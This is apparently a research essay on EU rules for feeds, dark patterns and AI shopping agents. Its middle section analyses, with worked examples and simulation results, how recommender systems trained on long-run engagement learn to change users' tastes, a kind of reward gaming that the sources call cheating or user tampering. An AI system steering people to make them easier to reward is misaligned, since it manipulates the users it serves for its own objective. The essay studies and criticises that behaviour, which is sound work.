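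The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, makes the opposite criticism (ITIF, 2026). Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. He has a point about the word "addictive", which implies a clinical finding that the Commission doesn't have. But the case for an off switch doesn't depend on that finding, since a person may reasonably want to stop autoplay without being ill. A mandatory ban for adults would need stronger evidence.

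Turning off these features would also leave much of the ranking unchanged. If a user disables autoplay and endless scrolling, the app can still choose the same videos in the same order and show the next one when she taps.

### Automated systems that make contracts

Articles 26 and 27 of the same proposal have a different trigger, the conclusion of a contract. According to Scannell (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, they cover software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. The software doesn't have to converse, so the definition includes a program that reorders washing powder unprompted. It also doesn't have to be an AI system as the AI Act defines one, and it still meets the definition if its user approves every purchase.

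When the shopper first uses such an agent, she would have to choose one of three settings. She could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above $100, or let the agent buy without asking. She could change the setting at any time. If she has kept the right to confirm, the agent would have to show her key information, including the price and the seller's identity, before she commits. Article 27 would relax some information duties when software acts on both sides of the deal.

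The strictest rule, Article 26(4)(b), covers conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose the conflict and get the shopper's confirmation, even if she had chosen full autonomy for the agent. Scannell compares this to a human agent's duty of loyalty, the obligation to put the client first.

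No comparable rule requires a ranking system to stop and ask the shopper. A marketplace that takes money to move pair A to the top has to label the placement as paid, and can then leave it there. The difference is defensible because the shopper sees the label and makes the purchase herself. It is harder to defend when an independent agent reads the marketplace's list for her. If the seller paid the marketplace and the agent's provider received nothing, the agent may have no conflict to disclose, even though the payment could determine which earbuds it buys.

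### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | Enacted law | Proposed EU law | Effect on a feed with no chat function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | AI Act Article 50(1), US companion chatbot laws, China's 2026 measures | KIDS Act duties for companions and chatbots | None |
| Effect on behaviour | AI Act Article 5(1)(a), Digital Services Act Article 25, Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Digital Fairness Act Article 10 | Applies if an authority can show the effect or its likelihood. The AI Act also requires significant harm |
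| Interface feature or ranking method | Digital Services Act Article 27, China's 2022 rules, New York and California feed laws | KIDS Act Article 9, Digital Fairness Act Article 17 | Applies without proof of harm. The American laws and the KIDS Act protect only minors |
| Platform size | Digital Services Act Articles 34, 35 and 38 | None | Applies from 45 million monthly EU users |
| Legal act | General contract and consumer law | Digital Fairness Act Articles 26 and 27 | None, because a feed doesn't conclude contracts |

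If an adult uses a video app with 20 million users in the EU, the app's provider must explain its main ranking parameters and may not deceive her. The provider doesn't have to assess how the ranking affects her sleep or politics, or offer a feed without profiling. The Digital Fairness Act would let her turn off autoplay. The KIDS Act would not protect her, and neither would the feed laws if she lived in New York or California.

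Services that rank their own catalogue, such as many subscription video services and news sites, generally fall outside the Digital Services Act's definition of a platform. Consumer law can reach them, but only for commercial practices. If a mid-sized social network's feed makes its users angrier about politics, a regulator acting under consumer law would have to present the problem as a commercial practice. A brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed widening the definition of commercial practices to cover all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. That would close the gap, but it would also give consumer authorities a say over political speech, where the free-speech objection is strongest.

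The two EU laws on interfaces may also conflict. Article 25(2) of the Digital Services Act gives precedence to consumer law, and the European Commission wants references to the old directive to be read as references to the Digital Fairness Act. But the new act would give precedence to the Digital Services Act where the two overlap, according to the Science Media Center's *Digitalregeln* (2026). Unless lawmakers clarify the text, a platform accused of manipulative design could argue under each law that the other applies.

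### Does existing law already suffice?

Companies told the Commission that it does, and that better enforcement would achieve more than new rules. Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that sceptics were concerned it would duplicate existing regulation. Another firm, Freshfields, warned of overlap and friction with the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and of bans on features that users value.

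Much of this is true. In its review of consumer law, the Commission concluded in 2024 that the main directives remain relevant and that their broad principles work. Sibony and colleagues say the rule on continued use consolidates how lawyers had already come to read the 2005 directive. Even Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act against addictive features, issuing a provisional finding against TikTok in February 2026.

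She replies that the practices spread anyway, because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. A blacklist would shorten that work, and so would central enforcement. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, central enforcement is the more important reason for replacing the directive, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, told the Science Media Center that the proposal also fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, such as shopping agents. The Commission estimates that its measures would spare consumers €13.7 billion a year in losses, a figure that includes wasted time and depends heavily on how that time is valued. *Beijing Business Today* reports that the Commission puts the yearly cost to business at €678 million.

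The companies are largely right that false scarcity labels and obstructive cancellation pages are already unlawful, and the new rules would mainly make them easier to punish. Their argument is weaker for how feeds order content. Outside the largest platforms, EU law requires companies to explain that order but seldom to examine its effects. The Digital Fairness Act would change this only if authorities and courts read Article 10 to cover ranking as well as buttons and banners.

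## Why a ranking system may learn to steer its users

A recommender system can raise its click rate by getting better at predicting what people like, or by changing what they like into something easier to predict or supply. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second method a form of cheating. The engineers specified the goal, accurate predictions of clicks, but not how the system should reach it. If training can reward a system for changing its users, the effects of its rankings need examining even when nobody at the company meant to influence anyone.

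### Recommendation as a repeated decision

An ordinary ranking model treats a person's tastes as fixed and predicts what she will click now. To account for the system's influence on those tastes, researchers model recommendation as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, which includes the user's tastes, takes an action by showing an item, and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. The action affects the next state, so showing an item can change the user's tastes. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later clicks count. At 0.9, a click at the next step counts as 0.9 of a click now, and a click at the step after that counts as 0.81.

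Suppose a video app can show a user either item X or item Y. She starts in state A, where she clicks X with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.4. Each time the app shows her Y, she has a 0.2 chance of moving permanently to state B, where she clicks Y with probability 0.9.

A system that maximises the next click shows X, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and she stays in A. Now take a system that maximises discounted clicks over time, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always showing X is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Once she is in B, always showing Y is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. Starting from A, the value V of always showing Y satisfies

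V = 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 9)

which gives V = 2.02 / 0.28, or about 7.2. The long-run system therefore shows Y and changes the user. It takes five showings of Y on average to move her, and each costs a tenth of an expected click compared with X. After that, every showing earns 0.4 more than X did.

| Discount factor | Value of always showing X | Value of always showing Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
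| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.21 |

Y becomes the better choice once the discount factor exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. At that level, a click five showings ahead counts for only about 5% of a click now, so steering can be the better strategy even for a system that gives little weight to distant clicks. To learn it, the system only has to detect that clicks rise some time after it starts showing Y, which requires no concept of taste.

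The result depends on how easily people change. If each showing of Y moved her with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, always showing Y would be worth about 4.8, and X would be the better choice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with little power over people will usually have no incentive to change them.

### Simulations of long-run optimisers

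Real platforms can't observe tastes directly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on the next political story. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for users' tastes, which affect clicks and can be changed by recommendations.

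Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a system's influence on that hidden variable as a means to later reward. They say a system exploits user tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later tastes. The long-run system in the example above does so, because it would show X if Y never changed anyone's tastes. The short-run system does not, because it would show X either way.

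They then trained a simulated recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. The recommender showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers built in one effect, loosely based on studies of polarisation, in which seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

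With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not usefully polarise, it mostly followed their existing tastes.

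A crude comparison policy, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best-performing one, earned a total reward similar to the trained policy's. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training still led to tampering. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by avoiding tampering, at least under these simplified conditions.

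Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-run and long-run systems on another set of simulated users. The long-run system earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71). But when the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' original tastes, the long-run system got about zero (−0.08) and the short-run system got 1.99. Both systems shifted users' tastes, but the long-run system shifted them more.

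Both studies show what training would do if people changed in the ways the researchers assumed, but not that people do change that way. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to steer users, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Drift without planning

A system retrained on its own data can shift users' tastes even if it optimizes only for the next click. Suppose the video app's short-run system shows Y in a random tenth of showings, to keep learning about it, and that users in state B still click X half the time. About 2% of the users still in A move to B with each showing. After a dozen showings, more than a fifth of users are in B, and Y's average click rate has passed 0.5. If the company then retrains the model on its logs, and the model can't distinguish the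 two groups, it will rank Y first for everyone. The remaining users will then move to B ten times as fast. A model that could distinguish the groups would keep showing X to users in A, so the drift would be slower.

Krueger and colleagues found another way a ranking system can learn to steer its users. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training "reveals", which the system would learn to act on given enough capacity and experience. Training for the next click normally hides the incentive to change users. But engineers often add an outer loop that compares several versions of a system and keeps the best performers. A version that happens to make its users more predictable will score well, so the loop keeps it, even though every version was trained only to get the next click.

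The researchers tested this on a toy news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. An outer loop regularly replaced the worst fifth of 20 learners with copies of the best. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%; below that, the loop produced less drift than ordinary training. Because the researchers built the influence on users into the environment, the experiment shows only that a change in training procedure can amplify such influence without any change in the stated objective.

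The automated search that adjusts Instagram's weights on live traffic is also an outer loop. It may favour settings that change people's tastes, depending on how long each trial lasts and what it measures. An inspector who examined only the ranking model might see a system that predicts the next response and miss the outer loop that selects the settings.

### Long-horizon training on real platforms

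Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, is the usual way to train a system to maximize reward over time. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) report in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on it, citing sources from 2019 to 2021. These deployments don't show how far ahead those systems optimized, how much of each feed they controlled, or whether any of them learned to change users' tastes. The scoring formulas that X and Instagram have described are closer to the short-run case, since they add up predicted responses to each post.

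According to the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, companies originally adopted long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but disappoints readers. A system that counts future visits can learn that clickbait drives people away. In the worked example, if Y made users leave the app instead of wanting more of it, a higher discount factor would favour X.

The same paper treats the spread of clickbait and angry posts as weak evidence that short-run systems have already learned to exploit people's reactions. Platforms have had to demote such posts deliberately, as one would expect if their rankers had been promoting them. But supply and demand could explain much of the spread. Outsiders can rarely settle the question because the companies hold the models and the data, and a company would mainly harm itself by proving that its own feed was manipulative.

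### Can designers remove the incentive?

Users' tastes can still drift under the obvious remedy of training only for the next click, as the retraining example shows. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between separate groups of users so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but failed in the news recommender.

Designers could instead try to reward a system for serving the right tastes, but they would have to say which tastes those are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original tastes, and each later one scores +100 by his new tastes. A system that maximizes the sum of these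 scores will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement maximize roughly this kind of sum, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time.

Judging everything by Bob's original tastes would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep recommending conspiracy theories to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem, in which a user develops an interest in politics on her own and is poorly served by a system that relies on her old preferences. The 2024 paper compares eight such rules and finds problems with all of them. Some permit influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that they often rule out everything except doing nothing.

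Penalising a system for changing users' tastes involves a trade-off between serving their original tastes and keeping them engaged. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues penalised a long-run system for moving users away from both their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The system's score, judged by users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of about 30%, to a level below that of the ordinary short-run system, though the paper describes it as slight. A company paid by the minute of viewing would be unlikely to accept such a drop voluntarily.

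### Do ranking systems count as agents?

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it. A ranking system scores high on two of them. Its goal is underspecified, because engineers tell it to raise engagement without saying which items to show, and its behaviour is clearly directed at a measurable target. The third, long-term planning, separates the two systems in the worked example. The fourth, directness of impact, is disputed because nobody approves the order of a feed before it appears, but the feed has no further effect until a person reads, clicks or buys.

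Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (causal power over an environment), goal complexity and generality. They don't rate a recommender, but the last two rows of the table apply their scales to one. The ratings in those rows are open to argument.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
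|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Feed trained on the next click | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed trained on clicks over time | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |

Like AlphaGo, a feed performs one task without supervision, and staff set its goal. Training it on clicks over time raises its goal complexity from 1 to 2, because it then pursues its single goal through a sequence of actions. The resulting system is similar to AlphaGo, except that it acts on people instead of a game board.

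Efficacy is the hardest dimension to rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when a system can affect the world only through human decisions, and they rate this below direct physical action. That makes sense for a single user, but a feed may have a tiny effect on each person and still reach hundreds of millions. They acknowledge that their matrix might need a further dimension for scale.

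In the worked example, the system changes the user just by choosing what to show her. So although Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe conventional recommenders as responsible for ranking and not for executing decisions, leaving the decision to the user protects her less than it seems to.

The characteristics that make a system agentic are therefore more useful to a regulator than the label "agent". A regulator could ask what a feed maximises, over what period, and who checks it. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling software agentic doesn't shift responsibility away from people, and they point out that an employer can be liable for harm done by an employee it hired negligently.

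### What separates influence from manipulation

Every ranking influences people, as teachers and friends do. Carroll and colleagues (2023) reviewed philosophical and technical accounts of manipulation and found that they define it in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A ranking system has an incentive to change its users when doing so would increase its reward in training. The incentive alone does little to show that the system will manipulate them, since it may never learn to act on it. Manipulation is also possible without an incentive, because even an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance.

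Requiring intent is meant to exclude such accidents. The paper quotes Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In Baron's view, a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, and doesn't have to know that he is manipulating anyone.

Covertness distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion, in which people know someone is trying to change their minds and can resist. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, offer guilt trips as a counterexample. A guilt trip can be obvious and still manipulative, and unlike coercion it doesn't remove the victim's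 other options, so covertness is better treated as a warning sign of manipulation than as a requirement for it.

It is also unclear what a feed's users would have to know. Most people realise that software picks their videos, but far fewer could know that it picked a particular video because its viewers tend to want more of the same.

Deciding whether a feed has harmed a user requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the alternative could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's app or no app at all. It also requires a judgement about whether the outcome is good or bad for her. If Y is a series of guitar lessons, the user in state B has taken up a hobby, but if Y promotes extreme dieting, she may be ill. The probabilities in the worked example are the same in both cases, so the mathematics alone cannot distinguish them.

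Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster would be manipulative, even though it is useful only because it changes them. Consent is a better test. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how much time they would want to spend on the service next month, and ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed. The later answers are imperfect, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his conversion. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but the platform still has an interest in how it words the question and uses the answer.

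### The objection that software has no intentions

If intent is defined by behaviour, a ranking system can have it without being conscious. Under Ashton's definition, as reported by Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This is one reply to the objection that a ranking system can't manipulate anyone because manipulation requires intent and software has no mind.

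It is hard to show that a ranking system has foresight, because a Q-learning system, for example, may store only an estimated value for each action, with no explicit forecast of how the user will change. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose avoiding this problem by comparing how the system learned to act with how it would have learned to act if its recommendations had not affected users' tastes. But this comparison requires a reliable model of how people change, and nobody has one.

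A behavioural definition of intent also gives awkward results. It would count the long-run system as intending its effect on the user, because the system chose Y for that effect, but would not count the short-run system, which moved towards Y through retraining. Both systems leave the user in state B, so she has the same complaint in either case.

The alternative is to look for intent or fault among people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing to an AI the intentions of its designers, its users or the product itself, or judging the AI by its foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. It adds that harms that seem trivial on one evening, such as leaving the laundry undone, can add up to years of scrolling.

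Foreseeability suits ranking systems best because it covers both the planned and the unplanned route to state B, and it places the duty on a company that can change the objective, the training and the tests. Baron's standard of recklessness leads to a similar result, since a company may aim only for more viewing and not care how its system achieves that. Dropping intent altogether would go too far, because it could treat a single harmful recommendation, made at random during testing, like a consistent pattern.

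If a company says it foresaw nothing because it never measured changes in its users' tastes, a court hearing a negligence claim would usually ask what a reasonable company in its position would have checked.

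## Experiments on defaults, nudges and dark patterns

A company can test whether its interface changes people's decisions by showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen users, keeping the product and price the same, and comparing what they do. Academic researchers have used this method for years, mostly on buttons, defaults and messages rather than on feeds. Their results show how much presentation alone can affect decisions, and how easy it is to overestimate that effect.

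### Selling a subscription with dark patterns

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tried to sell American adults a service they hadn't asked for. In the first of two experiments, 1,762 people answered questions about privacy and then read that the researchers had enrolled them in identity-theft protection. The service would be free at first and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers took no payments and told everyone the truth at the end.

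All three versions let people decline, but they differed in how hard it was. The control group saw one button to accept and one to decline. The mild version preselected "accept", marked it as recommended, and offered only "other options" as an alternative. People who picked that then had to choose between accepting and stating that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people had to wait through, followed by a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

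| Version | Participants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 644 | 73 | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 600 | 155 | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 518 | 217 | 41.9% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive version multiplied it by 3.7 (by more than four, according to the Law School's account). The aggressive group had 126 fewer people than the control group. If some people quit the survey under pressure, the group's acceptance rate leaves out some of those who resisted most. But even if all 126 were counted as refusals, the rate would be about 34%, three times the control rate.

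Price made no significant difference once dark patterns were present. People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than people with more. The aggressive version angered participants. The mild version produced no comparable backlash but still more than doubled sales, so a company that relies on complaints to detect manipulative design would tend to miss it.

The second experiment tested each technique separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now didn't increase sales. That last result may not apply to products that can run out, such as discounted earbuds, because the experiment offered identity-theft protection, which can't. It still suggests that the case for banning false urgency, as the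 proposed Digital Fairness Act would, depends more on the claim being dishonest than on proof that it increases sales.

The acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary shopping, because nobody had to enter a card number. The comparison between the three groups is more reliable, since they all faced the same simulated purchase.

### Consent banners on real websites

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) replaced this artificial setting with people's own browsing. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie consent banners on the websites they visited. Without any dark pattern, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised consent the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. The draft is preliminary, but its results fit the subscription experiment, in which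 obstruction was also among the most effective techniques.

Dark patterns are common. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an automated search of more than 11,000 shopping websites that found almost 2,000 of them. The survey behind the OECD's *Stronger consumer protections needed to address current and emerging harms* (2024) covered more than 35,000 people in 20 countries and found that dark patterns had affected nine in ten consumers. Such a survey is good evidence that people encounter countdown timers and hidden fees very often, but it doesn't replace an experiment because it can't show what people would have bought without them.

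The extra click is relevant to ranking because an item's position also affects how much effort it takes to reach. An item at the bottom of a long page is available to everyone, but users have to scroll further to get to it.

### How large is the effect of a nudge?

A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing its price. Most published experiments test nudges meant to help people, such as reminders to get vaccinated. Companies can use the same techniques to sell things, so the size of the nudges' effects also matters for judging commercial interfaces.

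To compare experiments that measure different things, researchers often use Cohen's d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. For a yes-or-no choice, a common conversion is

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who say yes with and without the nudge. If half of people would say yes anyway, a d of 0.43 raises that to about 71%, and a d of 0.04 to only 52%. By the same formula, the mild version of the subscription offer had an effect of 0.38 and the aggressive version 0.72.

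Effect sizes measured in standard deviations can mislead. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) examines a cafeteria experiment in which larger portions led customers to eat more. The recorded effect was 3.08 standard deviations, which is very large. It was inflated because customers who finished their main dish all got the same score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

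In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect size of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. They concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behaviour and that changing how options are organised works better than changing how they are described.

The main objection to this average is publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, and journals are more likely to print it, so an average of published results can be too high even if every study is honest. Statisticians look for signs of this, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big studies do, and then estimate what the missing studies would have shown.

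Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for publication bias. They averaged across several models of how studies go missing, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
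|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

For information and assistance, the corrected data favour an average effect of zero. For structure, they are inconclusive, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, or 0.49 with the most precise estimates. Structure is the category closest to ranking, so the paper's title is a poor guide to the effect a ranked page can have. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also criticised the original average, but named defaults as an exception.

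Replication Index disputes both corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, yet the corrected models imply that nearly half of all true effects are negative and that researchers failed to publish most of them. This result depends partly on the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If most nudges have almost no effect and a few have large effects, the published pattern could look much the same without many unpublished negative results. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

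The criticism of the symmetry assumption is good, but the estimate of 0.37 applies more narrowly because it excludes nudges that backfired. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, found one in the same dataset, with an effect of −0.24 in a study where people imagined ordering at a restaurant. A government choosing a nudge for the first time doesn't know whether it will backfire.

Newer reviews have mostly repeated the dispute on a larger scale. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, reports a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect size was 0.27. It was 0.29 after one correction for publication bias and 0.004 after another, which may have overcorrected. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, covered 269 meta-analyses and included financial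 incentives and training as well as nudges. Their average fell from 0.173 to a small but reliably positive 0.063 after correction.

### Academic and government trials

Some nudge trials run by governments can be studied whether or not a journal published them. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial that two American "nudge units" had run since 2015. These teams test behavioural methods in public services, for example by sending soldiers a simpler email about rejoining a savings plan. The paper analyses 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, alongside 26 trials from academic journals.

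The share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points with the academic nudges and 1.4 points with the government nudges.

Sample size helps explain the gap. A typical group in the academic trials had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. By the usual formulas, a result from a trial of that size is statistically significant only if the measured effect exceeds about 4.4 points. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, such a trial can reach significance only by overstating the effect at least threefold. The typical government group had about 10,000 people, so the threshold for significance was around 0.6 points.

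DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result were one-tenth as likely to be published. Without this publication bias, the average effect in academic trials would have been about 3.9 points. Most of the remaining difference arose because academics more often dealt with people face to face or changed how choices were laid out.

Some of the academic results were also wrong. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, found that the three largest effects all came from one study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. The study reported that telling shoppers the organic bananas cost no more than other brands raised their share of sales from 25% to 76%, but it had no random control group and compared its results with the previous week's sales. Another large "nudge" effect included the work of a professional chef who had changed a school's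 menu. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked half of the academic effects, dropped the faulty ones and lowered the average to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure.

The 1.4-point figure is the most reliable average in this literature, but it describes letters and emails from public bodies. It excludes changes to defaults, which the nudge units hardly ever tested. It is not an estimate of what a shopping app can achieve through a page it controls completely.

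### Defaults

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out designs, which preselect an option, and opt-in designs, which don't. The average effect was 0.68, close to that of the aggressive dark patterns. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

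Results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed none, and in two the default backfired. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than elsewhere, and worse in environmental ones. For example, Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which economists could pay to offset the carbon from their conference travel. Of those who had to opt in, 39% paid, compared with 44% of those who had to opt out.

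Defaults may work because people take them as recommendations, treat them as something they already have, or avoid the effort of changing them. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when defaults worked through either of the first two mechanisms. This makes it unlikely that avoiding effort is the whole explanation, and suggests that a company could strengthen a default by presenting it as expert advice.

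The researchers ran the usual tests and found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average. By one test, some large effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and including them would raise the average to 0.80. But the researchers warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Maier and colleagues got much lower figures after correcting for publication bias, though they pooled defaults with other structural nudges. Defaults probably have larger effects than messages, but 27 points may be too high an estimate for a typical default.

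Autoplay is a default, so even a much smaller effect would matter for the Digital Fairness Act's proposed off switch. These experiments suggest that more people would watch without autoplay if it were off by default, an option the European Commission rejected.

### What an average can hide

Some nudges can have large effects even if the average across many nudges is zero. According to Replication Index, the model that Maier and colleagues used implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.3. With an average of 0.04, roughly one nudge in five would then have a true effect above 0.3, and about one in eight would have one below −0.3.

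A government that picks one nudge can expect an effect near the average, but a platform can try many designs and keep the best. If it tried ten drawn from that distribution and measured each one perfectly, the best would have an expected effect of about 0.5. This exaggerates the gain for a real company, because much of the variation comes from differences between populations and settings that designers don't control. Still, companies that constantly test their designs, as Instagram does with its ranking weights, are likely to achieve larger effects than the average nudge.

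Averages also hide differences between people. For a yes-or-no choice, a rise of 1.4 percentage points means that, on balance, 14 people in every thousand did something they otherwise would not have done, rather than that everyone was pushed slightly. The consumer-law test of material distortion concerns this kind of change, and an experiment can show that it happened without showing to whom. In the aggressive version of the subscription offer, about 42 people in 100 accepted. About 11 would have done so anyway, but nobody can tell which of the 42 they were. A regulator that needs proof about an individual consumer will struggle even when the evidence about the group is overwhelming.

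Education made a difference to how people responded in the subscription experiment. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, citing earlier research, reports that nudges work better when people already wanted the option, but about equally well whether they decide quickly or carefully. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), a study of 123 randomised trials, also examines people's existing motivation as a reason why results vary between settings. This suggests that a nudge can't easily make people do something they dislike, which is reassuring, but less so for someone trying to stop gambling or scrolling, because part of them does want the option on offer.

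### Do warnings help?

Telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to protect them from it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when it is disclosed, and in some experiments open nudges worked better than covert ones. People may take an announced default as honest advice. Most of these experiments used nudges that people had little reason to resent, so a warning about a hidden fee might protect them better.

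Whether a warning works probably depends on how the page manipulates people. Stating the price clearly fixes a page that misleads people about it, but if a page hides the refusal button behind three screens, a notice that the page is manipulative doesn't remove them. Obstruction was especially effective in both the subscription and banner experiments, so a regulator that could choose only one remedy would do better to require that refusing be as easy as accepting than to require a notice.

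### From fixed designs to feeds

Almost all of these experiments measure one decision, such as whether a person accepts a subscription or a set of cookies. A feed influences hundreds of small decisions a day, and its effects could build up or wear off. The closest evidence comes from households that received repeated reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that the effect faded by only 10 to 20% per year after the reports stopped, which suggests that repetition forms habits. This finding doesn't establish whether repeated exposure to a ranking does the same.

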